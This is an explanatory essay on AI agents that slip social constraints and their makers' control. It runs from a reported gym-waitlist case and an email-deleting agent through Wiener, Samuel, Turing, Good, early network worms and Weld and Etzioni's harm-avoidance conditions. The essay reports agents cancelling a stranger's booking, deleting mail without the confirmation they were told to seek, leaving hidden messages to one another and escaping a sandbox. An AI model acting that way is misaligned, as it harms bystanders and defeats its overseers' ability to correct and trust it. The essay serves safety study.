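# Early warnings about AI agents that evade social constraints and their creators' control

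## What does it mean for an AI agent to be insulated from social constraints?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction. People pursue their goals under social constraints: law, punishment, reputation, conscience, custom and a shared sense of what a request means. An agent is insulated when these constraints affect it weakly or not at all. Writers have warned about such agents since 1960, long before they were available. They feared that the agents would lack the restraints people have, exploit weaknesses in rules and systems, and be hard for their makers to stop.

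### The fitness-class case

An incident that the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) reported on 10 August 2026 raises these fears on a very small scale. A man whom the ABC named only as Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, asked an AI agent to book him into a popular morning class at his gym. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent found that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that, as a test, it had cancelled the reservation of the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. He told it to undo the change, but it could not, and the stranger would have had to rejoin at the back of the queue. Andrew then had the agent write to the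 software's supplier to report the flaw.

Much of this remains unverified. The story rests on Andrew's account and his agent's messages, and Bonk (2026) used the word "reportedly" in the headline, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. The booking software company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. Anthropic, whose AI model the agent ran on, did not respond to the ABC, and no outlet has identified the person who lost the place. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, commented a day later but relied on the ABC's report and offered no finding of its own. Some readers of the security writer Bruce Schneier doubted the story because Andrew's employer gains if people think agents are powerful. One also noticed that the ABC's text gives both "months" and "several weeks" for the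 advance bookings. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, treated the story as real and said he had previously used this sort of example as a hypothetical.

More importantly, the retellings also disagree about the order of events. In The Next Web's reading of the ABC report, the agent cancelled the stranger's reservation before Andrew had asked for anything of the kind. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) and The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* both put Andrew's question first. If he asked first, he at least directed the agent's attention to the queue.

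Andrew was the operator, the person or organisation that runs an agent and sets its task and limits. A developer is an organisation that builds and trains the AI system. In this case, Anthropic trained Claude, the language model that worked out what to do, and a separate open-source project produced OpenClaw, the software that connects a model to tools and lets it act. Andrew combined them at home. The goal was a place in a class. The flaw in the booking software was a vulnerability, which broadly means any flaw in software, rules or human trust that someone can use to get a result its designers did not intend.

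An AI agent can be vulnerable because of how its goal is worded, even if its software has no programming errors. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of an agent whose task is to maximise the time a system stays running. Such an agent might switch off security updates, because they force restarts. Its goal mentions running time but omits the reason anyone wanted it.

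### Which restraints act on whom

Most gym members could not have found the flaw. A member who did would still have had reasons to leave the stranger's booking alone. The table lists those reasons and shows whether each can influence the software itself, the person running it or the company that made it.

| Restraint | On the agent | On the operator | On the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | No. Software has no legal duties. | Yes, though an offence may require that the operator knew. | Yes, for instance through liability for a defective service. |
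| Punishment | Not by fines or prison. A penalty during training can change later behaviour. | Yes. | Yes, through fines and damages. |
| Reputation | Hardly. Other people see the operator's account and not the agent behind it. | Yes, if they learn whose agent it was. | Yes. It has customers to lose. |
| Conscience | Only so far as training has produced something that works like one. | Yes, if the operator hears of the plan in time. | Yes, when its staff decide what to build and release. |
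| Custom | Partly. A language model learns from text about customs, but no onlooker can embarrass it. | Yes. | Partly, through professional standards. |
| Shared context | Partly. It can infer much of what a request leaves out. | Yes. The operator knows what he meant. | Weakly. The developer does not see the request beforehand. |

Insulation is a matter of degree, and it differs from one restraint to the next. AI agents are almost completely insulated from law. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the ABC that "software is not a legal person". He said the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model, or even the business that ran the faulty booking system might be liable instead. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* describes three Australian computer offences that cover this kind of conduct, one of which carries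 up to ten years in prison. All three require proof that a person knew the access or the change was unauthorised. Andrew had asked for a place in a class, and no outlet has reported any charges. If nobody knew beforehand and the agent cannot commit an offence, there may be no one to prosecute. That gap is probably widest the first time, because an operator who has already seen an agent cancel a stranger's booking will find it harder to plead ignorance if it happens again.

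The restraints in the operator's column work only if the operator can use them. Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, described several arrangements for unmanned vehicles in a talk that appears in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018). An operator may steer the machine directly, approve its decision before it acts, or keep the power to override a decision it has begun to carry out. Andrew could do none of these with the cancellation because he read about it after it was done, so any objection of conscience would have come too late. Ito also used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a driver who is supposed to supervise a self-driving car and takes the blame for an accident, although nobody could realistically have kept paying attention. Holding an operator responsible for every step of an agent's work risks the same result, because it puts pressure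 on the operator without providing a way to pass it on to the agent.

In the gym case, people disagreed most about the restraint that shared context provides. Bonk asked whether Andrew was supposed to request a class without any hacking. Few people would think to add those words when asking a human assistant, because the assistant already knows to book the class in the ordinary way. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* makes the general point that an AI trained to pursue a goal does not automatically inherit human judgement about acceptable means. According to The Next Web, the security researcher Florian Roth objected that Andrew had asked to go to the head of the queue when the gym offered no legitimate way of doing so. His objection is fair for the waiting list, but it does not cover the advance bookings, which answered a plain request for a class, and it does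 not fully cover the manner of the cancellation. A person asked "can you move me up?" can answer "no", and can check whether a cancellation would work without cancelling a stranger's place.

According to IBTimes UK, the agent apologised afterwards and conceded that it should have tested the move before making it for real. This does not show much conscience. The model could evidently produce a suitable apology, so it contained some information about the norm, but the apology is poor evidence of whether that information affected the agent's behaviour before the cancellation. The concession was also more about procedure than about the stranger's claim to the place.

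Ito also cited the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's proposal to see systems as products of four factors: technology, law, social norms and markets. This helps explain why a missing check in a gym's software matters. Technology can make an act impossible, whereas the other factors mostly work by giving people reasons not to do things they could do. Small businesses run a lot of poorly secured software, and they are protected partly because the few customers who notice a gap have reasons not to exploit it. If an agent is insulated from those reasons, only the technology can stop it. Bill Simpson-Young, who heads the Gradient Institute, an Australian AI safety organisation, told the ABC that the internet runs on "software that has holes" and that capable agents break the model on which it depends.

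### Social insulation and the sandbox

Social insulation concerns what an agent will leave alone among the things it can reach. Engineers use similar language about sandboxes, which are closed computing environments meant to keep a program from reaching outside systems at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing agents in a sandbox before release, and restricting what an agent can reach while its operator is still learning how it behaves.

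Confinement and insulation from social pressure can each occur without the other. Andrew's agent could reach a live booking system and send messages over WhatsApp, so it was not confined in the ways that mattered, yet it faced hardly any social pressure. An agent that drafts letters on a computer with no network connection would be confined but still under social pressure if a clerk read each draft and sent back anything rude or unfair.

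An agent can be both sandboxed and insulated from social pressure, and then the sandbox may be the only thing protecting other people from it. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents, during testing, used a loophole in the company's systems to leave messages for one another, and that researchers at first wiped this message board without knowing it existed. The agents later escaped their sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. A sandbox doesn't make an agent more considerate, so an agent that escapes is as insulated from social pressure as it was inside.

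### Three claims that can come apart

The worry about insulated agents combines three claims, which people who voice it often do not distinguish. The first is that the agent does not show restraint where a person in the same position would. The second is that the agent exploits a vulnerability to reach its goal. The third is that people cannot correct the agent by stopping it, redirecting it or putting right what it has done. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false, as a few invented cases illustrate.

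Suppose an operator asks an agent to recover fifty dollars from a friend. The agent sends a polite reminder every ten minutes throughout the day of the friend's mother's funeral, which is marked in a calendar the agent can read. Almost any person would have had the restraint to wait. The agent lacks that restraint, but it hasn't exploited a flaw in any system, and it stops as soon as the operator tells it to.

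Suppose a shop uses an agent to look for faults in its own website. The agent finds a way to apply a discount twice, tries this once on a test account, as its instructions permit, then reports the fault and waits. It has exploited a vulnerability, but a conscientious human tester would have done the same, and the shop can stop the agent at any time.

Correction can be the only thing that fails. An agent might be posting wedding invitations for a couple who then call the wedding off. They order it to stop, but the order is stuck in a queue behind a broken connection, and the invitations keep going out. The agent's task is decent, its methods are ordinary, and it would obey the order if it arrived. It is corrigible, meaning that it is ready to let people correct it or switch it off, but the couple cannot reach it.

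A reported case resembles this last type, though the fault was less innocent. TechRadar's *OpenClaw should terrify anyone who thinks AI agents are ready* describes a Meta executive who asked an OpenClaw agent to help clean up her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting emails without asking, and hundreds were gone by the time she shut it down from another device. It didn't need to exploit a security flaw, because she had given it access to the inbox.

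The claims also require different evidence and different remedies. A gym can repair its software, but this fixes only one vulnerability and leaves the agent just as ready to use the next. Training might make an agent more considerate without giving anyone a quicker way to switch it off. Failed correction bears most directly on loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system, although accounts differ on how lasting the loss must be. The other two claims help explain why people would need to correct an agent.

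Of the three claims, the gym case best supports exploitation, if the story is true. Missing restraint is likely, though Roth's objection and doubt about whether the question or the cancellation came first make it less certain. The evidence for failed correction is mixed. The agent did not resist correction. It told Andrew what it had done and wrote to the supplier when he asked, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes it as saying "sorry about that". But Andrew could not undo the result, even with an obedient agent, because it could remove a stranger from the list but could not put one back.

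## What did the first warnings say, before such agents existed?

Andrew read about the cancellation after his agent had made it, when he could no longer reverse it. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought this sort of delay would be a central danger of automatic machines. He was known for *Cybernetics* (1948), a book on control and communication in living things and machines. He lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and its journal *Science* published a version of the lecture in May 1960.

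Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the common belief that machines cannot be original because they put out only what someone has put in. People who believed this often concluded that a machine's makers would always control it, since they could step in whenever they liked. For the same reason, they dismissed the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener replied that the machines of Butler's day supplied only power, whereas those of 1959 also did some thinking and communicating.

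### How a program can outplay its programmer

Wiener's main evidence was a checkers (draughts) program from the computer company IBM. In the mathematical theory of games, a perfect player chooses each move on the assumption that both sides will make their best possible moves until the end of the game. Wiener first explained that the program did not play this way. Such play is feasible in tic-tac-toe, but checkers is far too large. *Will the computer outwit man?*, a Fortune magazine article (Burck, 1964), put the number of possible choices in a game at 10⁴⁰.

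Wiener also doubted that perfect play was the best policy against a real opponent, who has limits too. Admiral Nelson could attack boldly because he knew how little experience the continental navies had. If he had assumed they would always make the best possible move, he would have fought a long, indecisive and perhaps losing campaign. So a good player also studies the record of past games.

The simplest game-playing programs make no use of that record. They give each legal move a score and play the move with the highest one, using a formula such as:

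score = (a × pieces gained) + (b × command of the board) + (c × mobility)

If the programmer fixes the weights a, b and c, an opponent who finds a trick that works can keep using it. A learning program periodically reviews its earlier games, finds the weights that best separate its wins from its losses and draws, and plays on with those weights. Suppose the programmer had valued pieces at 5 and mobility at 1, and the review changed these to 3 and 4. The program would now give up pieces for mobility where the programmer would have kept them. The programmer chose what the program counts and how it adjusts the weights, but not the resulting weights.

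According to Wiener, such a checkers program could clearly beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that these programs escape "from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the program makes only legal moves and stops when someone switches it off. Its programmer could no longer predict its play, but could still correct it. Wiener also noted that the program was clumsy in the endgame because it followed the same strategy at every stage.

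### Why an objection may come too late

Wiener argued that a machine's unpredictable play points to a real danger when people lack the time to understand what a machine is doing. He accepted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but they might not do so before it had finished its work. A machine could finish first just by being faster than its makers, even if it was no more intelligent, as a car can hit a wall before the driver can react. People's understanding of their machines therefore had to improve in step with the machines' performance.

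Once a machine starts a task, people need time to notice that something is wrong, understand it and stop the machine. Wiener's condition was that they can prevent irreversible damage only if they complete all three steps before it happens.

His examples involve delays in different parts of that sum. People with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles but cannot stand, because their bodies do not tell them what position they are in. Similarly, an off-switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to press it. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, the delay is in stopping the broom. A boy makes it carry water and is close to drowning when his master returns. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the stopping charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

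The third example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. By the time its owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the factory has filled up with unsaleable bottles, and he goes bankrupt. The losses build up slowly, but the news reaches him even more slowly. So although Wiener emphasizes speed, his argument can also apply to a slow machine that nobody checks. In the gym case, T ended when the agent cancelled the booking, before Andrew had noticed anything.

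### Wishes and servants

A delay does harm only if the machine is doing something people don't want. Wiener's most serious example of how this could happen came from nuclear war. He thought it likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to train them would probably have wiped out humanity. A war game needs rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may, without any hostility to anyone, find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but leads to the nation's destruction. Engineers now call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the literal terms of a goal or score in a way its designers did not want.

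Wiener had been making this point for a decade. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter on past fears of new technology, describes an article he drafted for The New York Times in 1949, which the editor turned down. In it he predicted that machines would do what people ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do".

In 1960 Norbert Wiener used stories about magic to illustrate the danger of giving a machine a purpose that people don't really want. In W. W. Jacobs' "The Monkey's Paw", a man uses a talisman to wish for £200. An official from his son's factory then arrives to say that machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering £200 as consolation. Wiener thought such results were to be expected wherever two agents foreign to each other work together and one only partly understands what the other wants. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they had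 better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

One of his stories, from the Arabian Nights, does not fit the rest of his argument. A fisherman frees a genie from a sealed vessel and finds that it has vowed to kill him. The genie is malicious rather than too literal, and the rest of the argument does not depend on malice, so the example was easy for critics to attack.

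In Wiener's argument, disaster requires both a wrong purpose and a late objection, so people could avoid it by preventing either one. His comparison with slavery suggests why late objections might be hard to prevent. An owner wants a slave to be both subservient and intelligent enough to help, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated less intelligent Roman masters.

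Wiener's comparison of intelligent machines to Greek slaves is weak if it is meant to show that the machines will rebel. A slave had interests of his own, including freedom, and Wiener didn't explain how a machine would acquire any. The comparison works better as a point about dependence. A master who cannot follow his slave's reasoning ends up approving whatever the slave recommends, even if the slave is loyal. Wiener came close to this point when he wrote that automation takes away designers' and operators' effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

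### Samuel's reply

The most prominent reply came from Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher whose checkers program had learned to beat him. *Science* published it on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions a machine seems to have, he argued, are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer specified. He wrote that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

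Samuel's argument is a good answer to the malicious genie and to the idea that a machine might want to dominate anyone, but it does not answer the bottle factory, which has no will and does exactly what its program specifies. His phrase "put in" covers the rules a programmer writes and, in a sense, everything that follows from them, just as someone who writes down the axioms of geometry has put in every theorem without foreseeing them all. The final weights in a learning checkers program also follow from what the programmer put in, yet they may surprise the programmer. Wiener was worried about what Samuel calls "subsidiary intentions", because a machine that derives them correctly from a badly stated purpose will carry out that purpose competently.

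Samuel's point about will also does not answer Wiener's argument about speed, because a machine without a will can still finish before anyone objects. Some of Samuel's later remarks support that argument. He told Burck that his program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete an analysis in a few seconds that would take a person years. If checking the machine's analysis would take years, nobody can check a move before the machine makes it. This hardly matters in checkers, but it would matter a great deal if the machine were deciding whether to launch missiles.

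Samuel did have a reason to think people would stay in charge. According to Burck, he held that a machine cannot do anything, including program or design another machine, until someone has shown it how, and that showing it how takes a higher order of understanding than the machine is meant to have. People could therefore build more capable machines only by understanding more, and their control would grow with their understanding. If true, this would partly meet Wiener's demand that understanding keep pace with performance. But Samuel was describing programmers' general understanding of their methods, whereas Wiener wanted people to understand what a particular machine was doing in time to stop it.

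Samuel allowed one apparent exception. Some researchers were building machines out of artificial nerve cells, whose connections grew stronger when they produced successful responses, and in theory this might lead to something that acted independently of people. Samuel thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added that the parts alone would cost more than a quintillion dollars, but his own figures give about a trillion, a millionth of that amount. He assumed ten billion cells at 5 cents each, with as many as 10,000 connections per cell at 1 cent each.

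That exception has become important. The language models in today's agents are networks of simple units, though not copies of a brain, and training sets the strength of billions of connections between those units. Their developers understand the training procedure much better than the resulting network. Samuel's assurance that capability would come only with understanding fits his checkers program better than it fits these models.

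Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" (Samuel, 1962). Nearly twenty years later, in draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's for the mathematician P. R. Masani, he described Wiener's later attitude to automation as "an almost paranoid obsession" (Samuel, 1981). Wiener had died in 1964, and Samuel thought it ironic that he had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". By 1981 computers had done a great deal of good without causing the disasters Wiener described, but few of them had been set up in the way he feared, to choose their own strategy and act on it before anyone had looked at it.

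The same comments show that Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than Samuel's tone suggests. In the older paper, Wiener had written that machines had no independent will, and that their danger lay in the human stupidities and shortcomings to which they give material form. Samuel wrote that this conclusion was still valid. A badly chosen purpose is one of those shortcomings, so Samuel accepted much of the first half of Wiener's argument.

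Other critics did write about speed. Burck describes an article in *Science* in which David L. Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur L. Kobler worried that military computers would react too quickly for the people nominally in charge to make any judgements. Burck found the warning valid but one-sided, since it came from "supposition and extrapolation" and not from experience. He added that military and computer experts were already studying the problem, and that a business which left its judgement to a machine would be at the mercy of smarter competitors. He was fair to point out the lack of experience in 1964, but in his argument about business he assumed that competition rewards caution, when it can also reward whichever side acts first.

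### Turing and Good

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the theoretical groundwork for computing, made a blunter prediction several years before Wiener's lecture. Speaking on a BBC radio programme from Manchester, Turing (1951) said in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He thought this a likely result of greater intelligence but did not describe how it would happen.

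In a more cautious remark from the same year, quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing imagined that people might keep machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and would still feel greatly humbled as a species. His concern here was humiliation rather than loss of control, and he took it for granted that the switch would work and that people would recognise the strategic moments. Wiener questioned whether people would recognise those moments in time. Neither asked whether a machine might have a reason to protect its power supply, a possibility the computer scientist Steve Omohundro later illustrated with a chess-playing robot.

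I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing, linked the problem of control to machines that design machines. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, causing an "explosion", after which people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) described how engineers might reach this point. They would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend much more to reach that of a baby. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

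The best-known early warning is in Good (1966), which other writers often date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it.

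Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage often drop this proviso. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claimed that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He was urging people to go ahead, on a condition that is hard to rely on. People would most need the machine's advice about control if it were not docile, but then they would have no reason to trust it. A docile machine's advice would be trustworthy and could still be useful, since it might explain how to keep its successors docile. But Good was relying on a machine that is both far more intelligent than people and willing to be governed by them, two qualities Wiener had said were incompatible.

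### What the early warnings left out

Turing, Good and Wiener were all concerned with whether people could correct a machine. Turing predicted that people would eventually fail to, Good's hopes depended on their succeeding, and Wiener explained how they could fail even if the machine never resisted. The main example of a machine exploiting a flaw is Wiener's war game, where the flaw is in the scoring rules. Wiener said very little about social restraint. He could have discussed it when he wrote about "The Monkey's Paw", but he drew from the story only the lesson that people should communicate their purposes completely. If a man asked a decent friend for £200, the friend would not raise it by having the man's son killed, even without complete instructions, because he would have other reasons to leave the son alone.

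In Burck's article, the psychologist Ulric Neisser came closer to the missing point. He observed that human activity serves many motives at once, even when people think they are concentrating on one thing, whereas a computer works only on the problem it is given. People expect a human decision maker to do the right thing in unforeseen circumstances, but they could rely on a computer only in those its programmer had anticipated. Neisser thought this limitation harmless in technical work but extremely important in social, military and moral decisions. Burck suggested, on behalf of Neisser's critics, that single-mindedness was a merit because it kept irrelevant emotions and immoral drives out of the machine. Single-mindedness does keep out greed and spite, but it also keeps out shame and sympathy.

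*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on rival ideas of control, criticises "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" for taking the point of view of a designer rather than an operator or user. The essay contrasts it with a story by the security writer SwiftOnSecurity about Jessica, a teenager with a second-hand laptop who cannot afford security software and has no time to learn about free alternatives. Intruders record her through the laptop's camera and microphone. Nobody intended to fail her, but the experts who shaped computer security had mostly been thinking about armies and large organisations. Better specifications would not help Jessica if the people writing them did not consider users like her.

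The criticism is only partly fair to Wiener. The apprentice did not invent the spell, the man with the monkey's paw did not make the talisman, and the owner of the bottle factory may never have programmed anything. In the terms used for agents, all three are operators. Wiener's account mostly leaves out people who neither built the machine nor asked it for anything, like the gym member who lost a place in the queue. He wrote of the purpose that "we" really desire, as if everyone affected wanted the same thing, but an agent could serve its operator's purpose perfectly and still harm someone else.

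The essay also presents a gloomier account from the political theorist Langdon Winner, in which people lose control without being outwitted by a machine. They adopt a technology to improve their lives, arrange more and more around it, and eventually find that they are adapting to its needs. In the essay's military example, fighting becomes too fast for people to manage, and military analysts tell their civilian superiors that the only answer is to delegate still more of it to machines. Wiener worried that people would not know when to switch a machine off, but in Winner's account they may know and still be unable to manage without it.

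## What did the builders of software agents fear in the 1990s?

Wiener had to argue from checkers, a bottle factory and folk tales. By about 1990, when programmers were starting to build what they called software agents, they had two real cases to consider of programs that had escaped their authors' control on computer networks. These cases show how Wiener's steps of noticing a fault, understanding it and stopping the machine worked out in practice, although neither program was an agent in today's sense, since both followed fixed instructions.

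### Two worms

The first case happened at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in California, where more than 100 Alto computers shared a local network and many stood idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) described a way to use the idle machines. A worm was a program that ran in several segments, each on a different machine. If one segment stopped responding, the others found an idle machine and copied the program to it. The name came from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which nobody can kill a "tapeworm" loose in a network. One of the Xerox worms put a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, another telephoned people at times they had chosen, and a third tested the network connections of as many as 120 machines.

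One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines, and in the morning they found dozens of machines crashed. If anyone restarted one, the worm soon loaded itself and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted as it moved between machines. They could not tell where in the large building the worm was still running, and some of the machines were in locked rooms. They had vaguely worried about this kind of accident, so they had built in an emergency stop, a special message that ordered every segment of the worm to quit. The message stopped the worm, but 100 crashed machines were left around the building.

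Shoch and Hupp took all night to notice the fault and never fully understood it, but they could stop the worm because they had prepared a way to do so. They later added a "worm watcher", a separate program that could shrink or shut down any worm that grew past a set limit. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, one for over a month.

Shoch and Hupp also depended on the goodwill of the colleagues whose machines they borrowed. People sometimes left a disk in an idle Alto, and writing on it would have been "a profoundly antisocial act". They therefore built the worm without the software needed to write to a local disk. Enforcing a social rule through a technical limit was easy in a laboratory where the people who wrote the program also answered to the colleagues whose machines it used.

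On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released the second worm onto the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly for research. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit accepted that he wanted to expose poor security without interfering with anyone's work. His worm exploited flaws in common software and weak passwords. It checked whether a computer already had a copy, but Morris set it to copy itself anyway every seventh time it found one, and he underestimated how often it would check the same machine. A computer that it checked 70 times would have gained ten extra copies, all using up processing time. Switching a computer off cleared them, but people usually did that only once every week or two.

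Morris soon understood the fault but had no way of stopping the worm, which he had designed to be hard for other programmers to kill. He and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Shoch and Hupp had been slower to understand the fault in their program, but they had been able to stop it.

Nobody knows how many computers the worm reached. The press usually reported 6,000. GAO (1989), the audit office of the US Congress, found that this figure came from an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which someone had applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and put the losses between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm destroyed no files, and programmers,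 mainly at universities, removed it from most sites within two days. But no organisation was in charge of the internet, so people who found the worm did not know whom to tell. Many sites disconnected to protect themselves, which also cut them off from news of the repair. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly different program could have erased files or gone unnoticed for weeks.

A jury convicted Morris of a computer crime, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that he had never meant to cause any loss. The Second Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended to enter the computers without authorisation, not that he intended the damage. So a person who sends out a program to break into computers can be guilty even if its effects surprise him. The ruling is less helpful when someone sends out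 a program for a lawful purpose and it breaks into a computer along the way.

### Programs that run errands

Software agents were meant to run errands. Jacob Wobbrock, who surveyed them while he was a student at Stanford University, explained in *The Law and Policy of Autonomous Software Agents* (1998) that people used the word "agent" loosely, for anything from a cartoon helper on the screen to a program that travelled between computers. Many of these programs were autonomous. They could act without an instruction for each step, work out possible courses of action and learn from their users' habits. Some people called them softbots, short for software robots.

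Several software agents were already running. Maxims, by Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, learned which emails a person read first and sorted new ones to match. Jango searched hundreds of websites for the lowest price on household goods. Night on the Town, from the company General Magic, bought theatre tickets, booked restaurants and ordered flowers. Wobbrock wrote that computer use was moving "from manipulation to delegation". The builders expected demand for agents to grow because networks held more information than anyone could handle item by item.

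Wobbrock's thesis opens with a story about Victor, a lawyer whose agent, a cartoon scientist called Dr. Quincy, looks for a cheap boat, fetches a memo from his office computer and reserves two front-row theatre seats. Wobbrock then lists what could have gone wrong. The boat might be stolen. The agent might buy fraudulent tickets or enter a forbidden system on its way across the network. It might also delete an important email, much as an agent later deleted hundreds of the Meta executive's emails.

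Wobbrock called all of them malfunctions, meaning that the agent does something other than its job. The gym agent's cancellation was different because it did move Andrew up the list. Such an agent does its job by causing harm, a problem two researchers at the University of Washington had studied four years earlier.

### Deleting files to save space

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, feared that society would reject autonomous agents unless their builders found a credible way of making them safe. They subtitled the paper "a call to arms". The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They imagined a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. In another example, a construction robot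 fills a pothole as ordered but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

They worked with planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. An ordinary planner accepts any sequence that reaches the goal, so it has no reason to prefer archiving a file to destroying it. Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of condition. In both, C is a statement about the world, such as "this file exists":

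dont-disturb(C): if C is true at the start, it must still be true after every action in the plan.

restore(C): if C is true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

Both conditions use as their baseline the state of the world when the agent receives its order. If an operator wants all of Al Gore's files kept private and one of them is already public, the agent must not expose any others, but it need not make that one private. This means dont-disturb conditions can never contradict one another, since an agent can always satisfy all of them by doing nothing.

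A planner enforces a dont-disturb condition by checking each new action before adding it to the plan. Suppose the condition is that every file must either exist on the disk or have a copy on tape, and the planner is considering whether to delete a file called paper.tex. Deletion makes "paper.tex exists" false. The planner works out when this would break the condition, and the answer is whenever paper.tex has no copy on tape. It then has four ways to respond:

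- Disavow the problem, if the effect was already true at the start. That fails here, because paper.tex did exist.
- Confront it, if the action does harm only in certain circumstances, by making sure those circumstances do not arise. That fails too, because deletion always removes the file.
- Evade it, by arranging things so that the action no longer breaks the condition. The agent can copy paper.tex to tape first.
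- Refuse the action and look for another way to free some space.

The check itself is fast. Its running time is roughly proportional to the number of effects an action has multiplied by the number of terms in the condition. But ruling out actions can make the whole search longer, and in some cases the planner may never finish.

Restore conditions produce what Weld and Etzioni called a tidy agent. To find an old message, it might have to uncompress several mail files, and it should compress them again afterwards. The planner works out how to reach the goal before it adds steps to clean up. If it cannot clean up one part of the mess, it moves on to the next. Sometimes it will choose a method that leaves a permanent mess when a cleaner one was available. Weld and Etzioni had not run into this in the cases they tried, and they thought this was partly because most actions in software and in kitchens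 are easy to reverse.

Dont-disturb conditions override the operator's orders, so the agent must refuse to free space if the only way is to delete valuable files. The operator's orders override restore conditions.

This ranking would have mattered at Andrew's gym. With a dont-disturb condition that members keep their bookings, the planner would have rejected the cancellation. It could not have confronted or evaded the problem. If it found no other route, Andrew would have received a "no". With a restore condition on the same bookings, the planner would have cancelled the stranger's place, looked for a way to restore it, and left it cancelled when it found none. Somebody would have had to choose the stronger condition before anyone knew that the agent would meet a waiting list.

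The main weakness of the method is that it protects only the facts that someone has thought to list, and the agent remains free to disturb everything else. Weld and Etzioni had considered giving the agent a full ranking of good and bad outcomes, but they thought that in the worst case it would have to compare every possible plan to find the best. A short list of conditions was easier to compute with but captured much less of what people value. They did not claim to have found the right way to describe harm.

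The method also assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the world, that nothing changes except through its own actions, and that those actions always have the expected results. On a real computer, the backup tape may be faulty, and another user may be relying on a file that the agent moves. Weld and Etzioni called this the most important problem still to solve. Their conditions also could not express trade-offs. As they noted, an agent has to use up something to get anything done, and it is hard to specify how much it may use.

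Asimov's law also forbids harm through inaction, and they were wary of that part. An agent that guarded people against their own mistakes might undo their unfinished work, or neglect its tasks to watch for danger. They suspected that users would find such an agent "extremely annoying".

### Feeling in control and being in control

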